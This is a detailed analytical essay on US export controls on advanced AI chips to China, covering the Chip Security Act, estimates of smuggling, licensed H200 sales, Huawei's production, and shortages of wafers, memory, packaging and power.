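Congress is considering whether to make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the mechanism could be facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip. The Commerce Department would choose, and one method would be enough.

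A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act, with longer deadlines, in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions. It is a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal expertise but quotes the text at length.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
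| Rule on reporting suspected diversion and tampering to BIS | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms on exported chips | Commerce must require suitable ones | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

On the March timetable, a law enacted in December 2026 would bring basic tracking by December 2027 and might not bring stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030. The law would not cover chips that reached China before then.

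Rehman also objects that the bill describes inspections as "periodic". An operator who knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them, so Rehman argues for visits at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. This seems right, and the timing matters more because the Commerce Department could satisfy the law with audits alone.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private, and recalls their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Foster is the only source for the quotation, as Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's decision to impose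 Fleet Intelligence on foreign customers makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because nobody outside Nvidia has shown how well the system works when an operator wants to hide chips.

The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. The sponsors needed one last lawmaker's approval, and Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave it on 3 December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. It would also ban Blackwell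 exports to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access. The House could vote within days, but the defence bill is not yet law.

Foster plans to propose a stricter measure in 2027. Operating an advanced chip would require a licence, which the chip would verify before it could connect. This would deter smugglers more than tracking does, because a chip that doesn't work in China has no resale value there.

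### Has enforcement reduced the flow?

There is little evidence that enforcement has kept diversion small. Epoch's median estimate of diverted chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while investigations were already under way. But the temporary block on the H20 also gave Chinese buyers more reason to look for smuggled chips, so the rise doesn't show that enforcement failed. Without any enforcement, it might have been larger.

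If enforcement were making smuggling harder, the premium on smuggled chips should rise and the number smuggled should fall. If both rise, demand is probably growing faster than enforcement can raise the cost of smuggling. The quantity appears to have risen in 2025, but that year's 50% premium lies between the 28% and 106% markups in the two brokers' deals, so the premium shows no trend. Most of the prosecutions came in 2026, and there is no estimate yet of how many chips were smuggled that year.

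There is better evidence that enforcement shifts the trade to other routes. After Supermicro stopped dealing with Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly arranged for a Japanese company to place the order instead. The new licence requirement covers five countries, which leaves smugglers other routes to try. It doesn't cover Japan, Vietnam or India, and C4ADS found traders in Vietnam and India shipping restricted chips to China.

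Even if enforcement only moves the trade to new routes, it raises costs for buyers in China, because new front companies take time to set up and extra brokers take a share. Isabel Juniewicz compared Chinese customs records with Malaysia's, and officials could repeat that comparison every month for each transit country to find out whether enforcement is achieving more than that. If the gap between the records shrank for Malaysia while it grew for Vietnam or Thailand, the chips would be taking another route.

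## How far do the controls still limit China, given the leaks?

Chinese buyers pay a premium for smuggled chips, which they wouldn't do if they could get them at the normal price, so the controls must have some effect. The premium alone doesn't show how large the effect is. Although the controls clearly leak, they still limit China unless its firms would have about as much computing power without them. To judge that, we need to know how much computing power China has and how much more its firms would buy if they could.

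### China's stock at the end of 2025

The alleged cases on Epoch AI's list total nearly 300,000 H100e. That is about a quarter of what China had imported lawfully or made itself, which implies a legal supply of roughly 1.2 million H100e. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the world's stock, so the world had about 22 million.

| Estimate of smuggling | Smuggled H100e | China's total H100e | Smuggled share | China's share of the world |
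|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 8% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 13% |

Epoch notes that 660,000 H100e was comparable to what xAI, an American AI lab, had at the time. On the median estimate, all of China therefore had less than three times as much as xAI.

The smuggled share is a bad measure of whether the controls work, because it also rises when lawful supply falls. China's total includes about 220,000 H100e of H20s, which Nvidia sold there lawfully. If the United States had never allowed those sales and smuggling had stayed the same, the smuggled share would have been 40% instead of 35%, and China would have had fewer chips.

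The table leaves out rented chips. Adding a million H100e for remote access would bring the median total to about 2.9 million, or 13% of the world's stock. That is a lot of computing power, but still a small share for the world's second-largest economy.

### What Chinese firms would buy

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but performs the same number of operations per second, so the orders came to more than 2 million H100 equivalents. That is more than China's total stock of AI computing power at the time, and about four times what Epoch estimates smugglers brought in during 2025.

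A buyer who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to inflate it, and it costs little to order a chip that either government may block. But even half the reported orders would have been about twice the smuggled supply of 2025. ByteDance's budget also makes the total more plausible. The company planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed H200 sales, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Reuters. At the quoted price of 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight H200s, that would buy more than 500,000 H200s, although ByteDance may have meant to spend some of the money on other chips for use abroad.

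Chinese companies that could import H200s might rent fewer chips abroad. But even if they had received all 2 million H200s and given up every chip they rented abroad, they would still have gained about a million H100e.

The most serious objection is that Beijing would not have let Chinese companies import that many chips. The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials could end up approving fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, the work of running a finished model. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), says Beijing's priority is to create customers for Chinese chip makers,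 even though Nvidia's hardware is better.

Chinese companies wanted to buy enough H200s to double the country's stock of chips in a year, but their government seemed willing to let in only enough to raise it by about a tenth.

Later evidence suggests that the companies' demand was real. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker graphics cards that comply with the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The orders were worth more than $35 billion at list price. Firms that already had all the computing power they wanted would have little reason to order so many second-choice chips.

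Prices also suggest that the chips remain scarce in China. One person told Reuters that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes a lower price in a public procurement record, where a Chinese university agreed to pay 437,350 yuan per H200 card. That was still more than twice the price per chip that Nvidia had quoted for licensed sales.

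### What Nvidia sold lawfully

Epoch estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the American licence requirement of April 2025. Those chips had the computing power of 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), so China paid about $82,000 per H100e, three times the quoted price of an H200. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because H100e ignores memory, and the H20's memory makes it good at inference. But for training, a smuggled H100 at a 50% premium would have been much cheaper per operation than a lawful H20. The controls therefore limited China partly by making lawful computing power expensive, even when they let many chips through.

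The H200 was a better chip at a lower price per operation, but few reached China. On 24 February 2026, more than two months after President Trump said he would allow the sales, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia then announced that it had licences for "small amounts". It reportedly stopped producing the H200 in early March, though TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026) cites a Chinese outlet's report that Nvidia could expand supply again within about three months.

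By mid-May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written digest of news reports. H200s for China then brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), another digest. In November, Reuters reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia gave that figure on an earnings call, where it also said the shipments had stopped.

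At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, or roughly 5% of China's stock at the end of 2025. Some of them may not have reached the mainland. Reuters's sources said several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval.

The Hong Kong chips would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, far more than Nvidia has reported selling. Nvidia or its distributors may therefore still own most of them, unless the sources overstated the number. The stockpile is more than twice the 250,000 chips that Nvidia had reportedly made by March. Nvidia either resumed production or drew on older stock, which Reuters had reported at 700,000 units in December 2025.

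If Beijing had admitted those 600,000 chips, China's stock would have grown by almost a third. More American licences would have made little difference, because the chips were already nearby. By late 2026, Beijing's import policy was limiting lawful H200 purchases more than Washington's export policy. Washington still banned the better Blackwell chips, but sellers in China were offering Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan each, according to the same person who quoted the H200 price.

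### An approved company with an empty office

A licence is supposed to ensure that the American government knows who will get the chips. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a New York Times investigation republished in Turkish, casts doubt on this. The Commerce Department had allowed New Matrix, a 17-month-old Chinese company, to build H200s into AI servers. At the company's registered address, in an industrial park outside Beijing, the reporters found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling.

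Corporate records link two of New Matrix's main owners to companies connected with Wise Road, a private equity firm that the United States blacklisted in 2024, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation. Two analysts told the reporters they believed New Matrix might be a front. The reporters had already found an apparently unused office at Maginfra, another approved company. Analysts link Maginfra to the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

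An empty office is more suspicious here than it would usually be, because assembling servers requires a workshop and staff. It doesn't prove that New Matrix is a front, since firms sometimes register at addresses they don't use. Nobody has reported how many chips New Matrix was allowed to handle or whether it received any, so the case is better evidence about the quality of the checks than about the volume of leaks.

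BIS says it carefully reviews every application for national security risks and has hired more than 90 enforcement officers this year. But The Information reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals and sometimes told them to approve exports over other departments' objections (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the Times that neither Commerce nor Nvidia was doing enough to check that buyers kept to their licences (Tom's Hardware, *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*).

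Smuggling estimates would miss chips imported by a front company with a licence. The chips would cross the border with valid papers and be counted as lawful imports, even if a blacklisted company ended up using them.

### Do licensed chips replace smuggled ones?

Licensed sales increase China's computing power unless each licensed chip replaces a smuggled one. Supporters of the sales must assume this replacement if they argue that China will get the chips anyway, so Nvidia may as well sell them openly and the American government may as well collect its 25%.

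The American block on H20 sales to China, from April to July 2025, is the closest thing to an experiment. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of chips entered China during the block, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100e. Lawful H20 imports before the block averaged about the same per quarter, if the 220,000 H100e arrived evenly over five quarters. Epoch adds that lifting the block seemed to reduce demand for smuggled chips at first.

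Smuggling appears to have roughly replaced the lost H20s, then declined when they became available again, but the block may not have caused the smuggling. Nobody measured the trade in the same way just before April, so some or all of the 44,000 H100e might have arrived without the block. The best-selling smuggled chip was the B200, which was only then becoming widely available and would have attracted buyers whatever happened to the H20. The two chips were also not close substitutes, since a company might want H20s to run its models and B200s to train them.

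What happened after July is even less clear. Beijing soon restricted H20 imports, so lawful sales never resumed on a scale that would have shown whether smuggling stayed low. Epoch says it is unclear whether the illegal trade recovered. Some buyers may have only delayed buying from smugglers while they waited for cheaper lawful chips.

A simple example shows when licensed chips should replace smuggled ones. Suppose Chinese firms want a million chips at the lawful price, and smugglers can bring in 300,000. A licence for 200,000 leaves demand for 800,000, so smugglers can sell nearly as many as before. Their price will fall somewhat and a few smugglers may give up, but most of the licensed chips will add to China's supply. A licence for 900,000 leaves demand for only 100,000, so smuggling should fall by at least 200,000.

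The licensed sales of 2026 look much more like the 200,000 case. Nvidia sold perhaps 89,000 H200s in its biggest quarter to companies that had ordered more than 2 million, and asking prices for smuggled servers still rose sharply. Most of those H200s probably added to China's supply. Their buyers would have had good reason to prefer them to smuggled ones, since Nvidia's quoted price in December 2025 was about 15% below the unofficial price. But other firms were apparently ready to replace any that left the unofficial market.

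Blacklisted buyers can't switch to licensed chips, but they could benefit if other firms do. For example, if Alibaba stopped competing for smuggled H200s, a military university would pay less for them.

### What China makes itself

Chinese chips are the other alternative to smuggling, and Huawei makes most of those for which there are good public estimates. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were the more powerful 910C. At 0.77 H100e per 910C, and about half that for the older 910B, Huawei's two-year output comes to roughly 760,000 H100e.

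The H20s add 220,000 H100e, which brings the sum to 980,000. That leaves about 220,000 of the 1.2 million for other Chinese chips and for the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold before October 2023. The parts fit the total reasonably well, although Epoch may have used similar production estimates.

Much of this "domestic" output depended on processor dies that TSMC made for Huawei in breach of American rules. If there were 2 million of those dies, as officials told CSIS, they were enough for around 580,000 H100e after packaging losses. Patel and colleagues' count of more than 2.9 million would be enough for about 840,000 with the same losses, or 1.1 million with none. Even on the lower count, if Huawei had used most of the dies by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the computing power in China came from smuggled chips or TSMC's dies. That figure is stronger evidence that the controls leak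 than the 35% from smuggling alone. It doesn't show that the controls fail to limit China, because it doesn't measure how much more computing power China would have had without them.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of TSMC's dies by mid-2026, but they thought the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could replace them, supplying more than a million dies by devoting only a small part of its advanced capacity to Ascends. They expected a shortage of HBM instead. Once the foreign stockpile ran out, Huawei would depend on CXMT, a Chinese memory maker with little experience of producing HBM.

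They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or around 200,000 H100e. With unlimited HBM, they thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs, or almost 4 million H100e, which would be twice China's total at the end of 2025.

I would not put much weight on the 5 million.

The high forecast would have required Huawei to raise output sixfold in a year and to have enough working dies, packaging and customers to match. The low forecast could also be wrong, because it was made in September 2025 and assumed that nobody smuggled HBM into China. Patel and colleagues warned that CXMT might do better than they expected. But even if the gap between the two forecasts were much smaller, the ban on memory would still be depriving China of more computing power than smugglers were bringing in.

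Chinese chip makers have nevertheless gained customers. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that they had 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Mills takes this as a sign that the controls have sped up the development of alternatives. They probably have, but a local firm's market share also rises when a government bans its main competitor. Market share also doesn't show whether Chinese customers can get as many chips as they want.

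### Does China already have enough?

Jensen Huang has argued that China already has plenty of computing power, and that its military doesn't need Nvidia's chips. John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, told the New York Times that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". If they are right, the controls cost American companies sales without depriving China of anything important.

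Chinese AI companies say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model, and that the company still ran most of its work on Western hardware. Companies that want export rules relaxed have a reason to complain of shortages, but the high prices and the orders for weaker cards support their claims.

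Huang's position is also hard to reconcile with his case for selling to China. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. That market is valuable only because Chinese firms want many more chips than they have. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, which implies that Chinese demand is very large even through foreign data centres.

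Huang has a better argument if "enough" means enough for a particular purpose, because a national shortage doesn't stop a government or a big company from giving its most important project the chips it needs. Tencent's rented B200s equal only about 2% of the stock inside China, but a cluster of that size can train a powerful model. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens says this training may have happened in data centres outside China.

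The shortage matters more for work that needs many chips at once, such as serving hundreds of millions of users while also running large experiments. A company with too few chips has to choose between them. The controls can therefore hold back China's AI industry as a whole without preventing any particular model or military program from being built.

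## Why can't chip makers simply make more?

Only a few factories can supply the wafers, memory and packaging for AI chips, and expanding them takes from most of a year to several years.

### Three inputs for one chip

Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet light machines needed to print the finest circuits onto a wafer. TSMC names each generation of its process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips use 4-nanometre processes, while Vera Rubin and the latest Google and Amazon chips use 3-nanometre ones.

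Memory makers build HBM by stacking eight or twelve layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. HBM therefore competes with laptop and phone memory for the same factories. Packaging adds a base that connects the processor to its memory stacks.

Since every chip needs all three inputs, the scarcest one sets output:

finished chips = smallest of (processors, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging slots)

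Suppose each chip needs one processor, eight memory stacks and one packaging slot. In one month, factories can supply 120 processors, 800 stacks (enough for 100 chips) and 80 packaging slots.

| Change | Processors | Chips the memory could supply | Packaging slots | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 50% more memory | 120 | 150 | 80 | 80 |
| 50% more packaging | 120 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
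| 50% more of both | 120 | 150 | 120 | 120 |

The extra 400 memory stacks in the second row don't produce any more chips, because TSMC has no free packaging slots for them. Expanding packaging by 50% raises output by only 25%, because memory then becomes the scarcest input. A company can therefore truthfully report that one shortage is over while its customers wait as long as before.

### How tight each input is

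In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times capacity, which is the best-known figure for the shortage. Customers may have inflated it by ordering more than they needed, a practice that may also have inflated China's demand for H200s.

TSMC also makes its own estimate of demand, which should remove some of that padding. Park (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean report on the company's October 2026 earnings call, writes that TSMC said even this estimate exceeded supply and that it expected supply to be tighter still in 2027. Zheng (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高*, a Chinese report on the same results, writes that Wei said the gap was still large but he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow. The two accounts differ about 2027, but neither suggests that the shortage was about to end.

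Last winter, the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all said they had sold their entire HBM output for 2026. Micron also said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory.

The new capacity planned then would have done little to relieve the shortage during 2026. Samsung aimed to expand its HBM production by almost 50% by the end of the year, but it had only about a fifth of the market, so this would add roughly 10% to the total. Most of the added capacity was for the next generation of HBM, which the H200 and B200 don't use. Memory was still a concern in October 2026, when an analyst on TSMC's call listed HBM among the possible constraints on AI, but an analyst's remark is much weaker evidence than a memory maker's order book.

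Sources disagree about whether packaging capacity is short. In March 2026, the Institute for Progress said TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was oversubscribed until at least the middle of the year. A month later, Jensen Huang said that packaging was "in fairly good shape", in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Jensen Huang*. Huang said the industry had doubled capacity several times and TSMC was now expanding packaging at the same rate as wafers.

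Both accounts could be true, because Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's expected CoWoS packaging output for 2026, while Google had reportedly asked for more than TSMC could supply. Packaging can also keep pace with wafer production and still be scarce if wafers are scarce.

Later reports support the more pessimistic account. In July, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that packaging was still in short supply, as were TSMC's two most advanced wafer processes.

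### How long expansion takes

Estimates of how long it takes to expand chip production range from months to seven years, largely because they describe different kinds of expansion.

| Kind of expansion | Time needed |
|---|---|
| New packaging machines | At least seven to nine months for delivery, then installation |
| A new factory using an existing wafer process | About 15 to 20 months from announcement to production, in a recent case |
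| A new generation of wafer process | Five to seven years, including development |

The delivery time for packaging machines comes from *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). The middle row describes an extra 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan. TSMC announced it in October 2026 and plans to start production in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. TSMC may have begun planning before the announcement, so the full time could be longer.

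The longest figure, which Wei gave in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), covers developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high-volume production. The 3-nanometre process already exists, so a company that wants more of those wafers would face a wait closer to Huang's figure of two to three years for more chips or packaging.

New memory factories take years too. SK Hynix and Micron were already building theirs by March 2026, but didn't expect mass production before 2027.

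Packaging capacity should grow fastest. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, projects that TSMC's packaging capacity will double from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. If wafer and memory production grow more slowly, some of that new capacity will not increase chip output.

Chip makers depend on suppliers of their own. In July 2026 TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, because it prepared with toolmakers well in advance. By October it had acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply, but it had not changed its spending plans.

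AI companies can get more chips before new factories open if other industries get fewer. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would use 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That shift would give AI 43% more wafers even if TSMC's total output stayed the same, and phone makers would be among those getting fewer. Nvidia reportedly planned to make 30–40% fewer of certain gaming cards and use the memory for AI chips. The supply of AI chips is therefore more flexible than the supply of chips in general, but once AI uses 86% of the wafers, few are left to shift from other industries.

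TSMC can also convert machines from its 5-nanometre family to 3-nanometre production, because the two share 85–90% of their tools. This is quicker than building a factory, but it takes capacity from the processes that make the H200 and Blackwell.

### Who gets the chips

When buyers want more chips than are for sale, the seller can raise the price until buyers want exactly the number available. This is called the market-clearing price. The seller can instead ration the chips, which means sharing them out by some rule other than price, such as who ordered first.

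Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips to sell, and demand depends on the price as follows.

| Price per chip | Chips buyers want | Unfilled orders |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 150 | 50 |
| $35,000 | 125 | 25 |
| $40,000 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips to sell. At $30,000 each, it sells them all and leaves buyers waiting for another 50. At $40,000 each, it still sells all 100, but takes in $1 million more and has no queue. At the lower price, a buyer willing to pay $45,000 may wait behind one who would not have paid $35,000. The buyer who gets the chip first can then resell it at a profit, even without the higher prices that smugglers get in China.

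Huang told Patel that Nvidia holds its price and never sells to the highest bidder. Nvidia first works out forecasts with its customers, but a customer joins the queue only when it places an order. Nvidia then fills orders "first in, first out", except that it may serve someone else first if a customer's data centre isn't ready. Huang said Nvidia doesn't charge more in a shortage because customers should be able to depend on the price they were quoted.

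The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't believe this account. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he argues that a company with no favourites would raise its prices, and that a strict queue would have led to a different allocation. He also finds it implausible that buyers whose survival depended on getting chips didn't lobby for a better place in the queue. Mowshowitz has no inside information, but he owns Nvidia shares, so he has no obvious financial reason to attack the company.

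His doubts about the queue seem reasonable, though they don't prove that Nvidia favours some customers. A company may hold prices down to keep good relations with customers who will be buying for years. But even if Nvidia follows Huang's rule, it has plenty of discretion, because it helps customers with their forecasts and judges whether their data centres are ready. Nvidia's reported demand that smaller cloud firms hand over customer lists, and its right to take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule, would give it more discretion.

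The price isn't permanently fixed either. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the financial year that starts in early 2027. This is consistent with Huang's promise, which was only to honour prices already quoted. Higher prices would shorten the queue if they put some buyers off.

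TSMC rations too. In June 2026 Wei said that customer demand "has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*), but he told shareholders that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before*). Some customers had reportedly offered twice the normal price for wafers, which is a good sign that the normal price was below the market-clearing price. TSMC may not hold every price down, since it has reportedly considered charging 20% more for packaging (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

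### Are chips the real limit, or is electricity?

A chip is useless until someone installs it in a building with enough power and cooling. If American companies have more chips than they can plug in, data center capacity limits their computing power, not the supply of chips.

AI servers need a lot of electricity. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Grunewald estimated, for the suspicious Thai orders, that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts. At that ratio, the equipment Nvidia sold that quarter would need over 4 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. This is a rough guide, since systems differ in price per watt and the revenue includes some equipment besides servers.

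Huang thinks electricity is a harder problem than chip production. He told Patel that no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years, while energy takes a long time, and that the hardest shortage is of plumbers and electricians. His rule of passing over customers whose data centres aren't ready supports this view, since Nvidia wouldn't need it if every data centre were finished on time. But Huang has an interest in this view, because it shifts the blame for slow growth away from Nvidia and its suppliers.

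Unsold H200s are another sign that space was scarce. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 of them in late 2025, when one rented for about $4 an hour, up from $3.20 a year before. At that rate, a chip bought for $30,000 would earn back its price in 7,500 hours, or about ten months of constant use. A cloud company with an empty, powered building should have wanted to buy them. Many companies may instead have been saving their limited space for Blackwells, which do more computing per watt.

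The chips may have gone unsold for other reasons. The buyer would have had to pay for servers, networking and electricity on top of the chips, and customers with long contracts often pay less than the hourly rate. Some companies may have expected H200 rental prices to fall once more Blackwell chips arrived.

In Zhang's transcript, Wei says that TSMC sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and that they found the cloud companies well prepared. Park reports that TSMC still expected demand to exceed supply after allowing for electricity and customers' finances. TSMC has good reason to get this right, because it would be left with idle factories if its customers ran out of power. But it also has a reason to reassure investors, and it hasn't published its teams' findings.

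Wei named power among the industry's bottlenecks in June, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*. Mowshowitz expects power to limit chip sales within a few years but doubts that it had mattered much by April 2026.

The evidence slightly favours chips as the main limit in late 2026, with power limiting particular sites. Nvidia's customers doubled their spending in a year, which is unlikely if they had nowhere to put most of what they bought. But sales figures include any delivered chips that are still in boxes. Buyers' records of how many chips were waiting for electricity, and for how long, would be much better evidence than sellers' statements.

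The answer affects what a buyer loses when chips go to someone else. A buyer without enough electricity to run the chips loses nothing until the date it could have started using them. Suppose an American cloud company has ordered 10,000 chips but has power for only 6,000. If Nvidia sends the other 4,000 to another customer, the company loses no computing power at first. But if a new building with enough power opens in three months and the replacement chips take nine, the company loses six months' use of 4,000 chips.

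### Has the fall in AI shares shortened the queue?

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, partly because investors doubted that companies could keep paying for so many data centres. If those companies had cut their orders, chips might no longer have been scarce.

By late November, chip makers had reported no sign of a slump in demand. TSMC said in October that it had seen no slowdown, on a day when Asian chip shares were falling heavily. On 23 November its advanced capacity was still short of demand, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心* (2026). That report came from a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to support confidence in the economy, where an executive would have been unlikely to announce a slump.

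Nvidia's forecasts are stronger evidence because investors can check them against results. In November the company predicted revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, 12% more than in the quarter just ended, and raised its growth forecast for the next financial year to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). The quarterly forecast assumed no revenue from AI chips for data centres in China.

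Even so, we can't tell from strong sales whether the queue has shortened. In the earlier example, buyers want 150 chips at $30,000 and Nvidia has 100. If falling share prices led them to cancel orders for 30, the queue would shrink from 50 to 20, but Nvidia would still sell all 100 chips. Its sales would fall only if buyers cancelled more than 50. Cloud firms that rely on borrowed money would probably cancel first, and better-funded companies further back in the queue could take their places.

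## Does a chip sold abroad leave another buyer without one?

When buyers are already waiting for chips, selling one abroad usually leaves another buyer without one. If factories can't raise output for several months and a customer is waiting for every chip they finish, Nvidia can fill an order from Shanghai only by making another customer wait longer.

How many chips other buyers lose depends on the length of the queue. Suppose again that factories can finish 100 chips in a quarter, that Chinese buyers want 30, and that Nvidia delivers those 30 first.

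| Demand outside China | Others get, without the Chinese sale | Others get, with it | Displaced chips | Additional chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 85 | 85 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

Even when demand exceeds supply, an exported chip displaces a sale to another buyer only if it uses up something scarce that the producer could otherwise have turned into a chip that buyer wants. In its March 2026 report, which calls displacement "diversion", the Institute for Progress examined whether this was true of the H200 and reached opposite conclusions about chips in stock and chips not yet made.

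### H200s already in stock

Selling a chip already in stock to China leaves an American customer without one only if at least one American customer would buy it at the price Nvidia offers Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that any would. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. By then Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s, while customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells.

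Some evidence, however, suggests that other buyers wanted these chips. Nvidia said that the Hopper chips already installed in data centres were fully in use, and the H200's Chinese price of about $27,000 was below the $30,000 to $34,000 that online sellers were asking. But some large customers could reportedly buy H200s for $17,000 to $19,000. If American cloud companies were turning the chip down at that price, they would not have bought it at $27,000.

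The test is too strict in one respect, because it doesn't measure how many chips American buyers would go without. A single American university that wanted eight H200s would satisfy it, even if nobody wanted the other 699,992. If the stock was large enough to serve everyone, the university would lose nothing.

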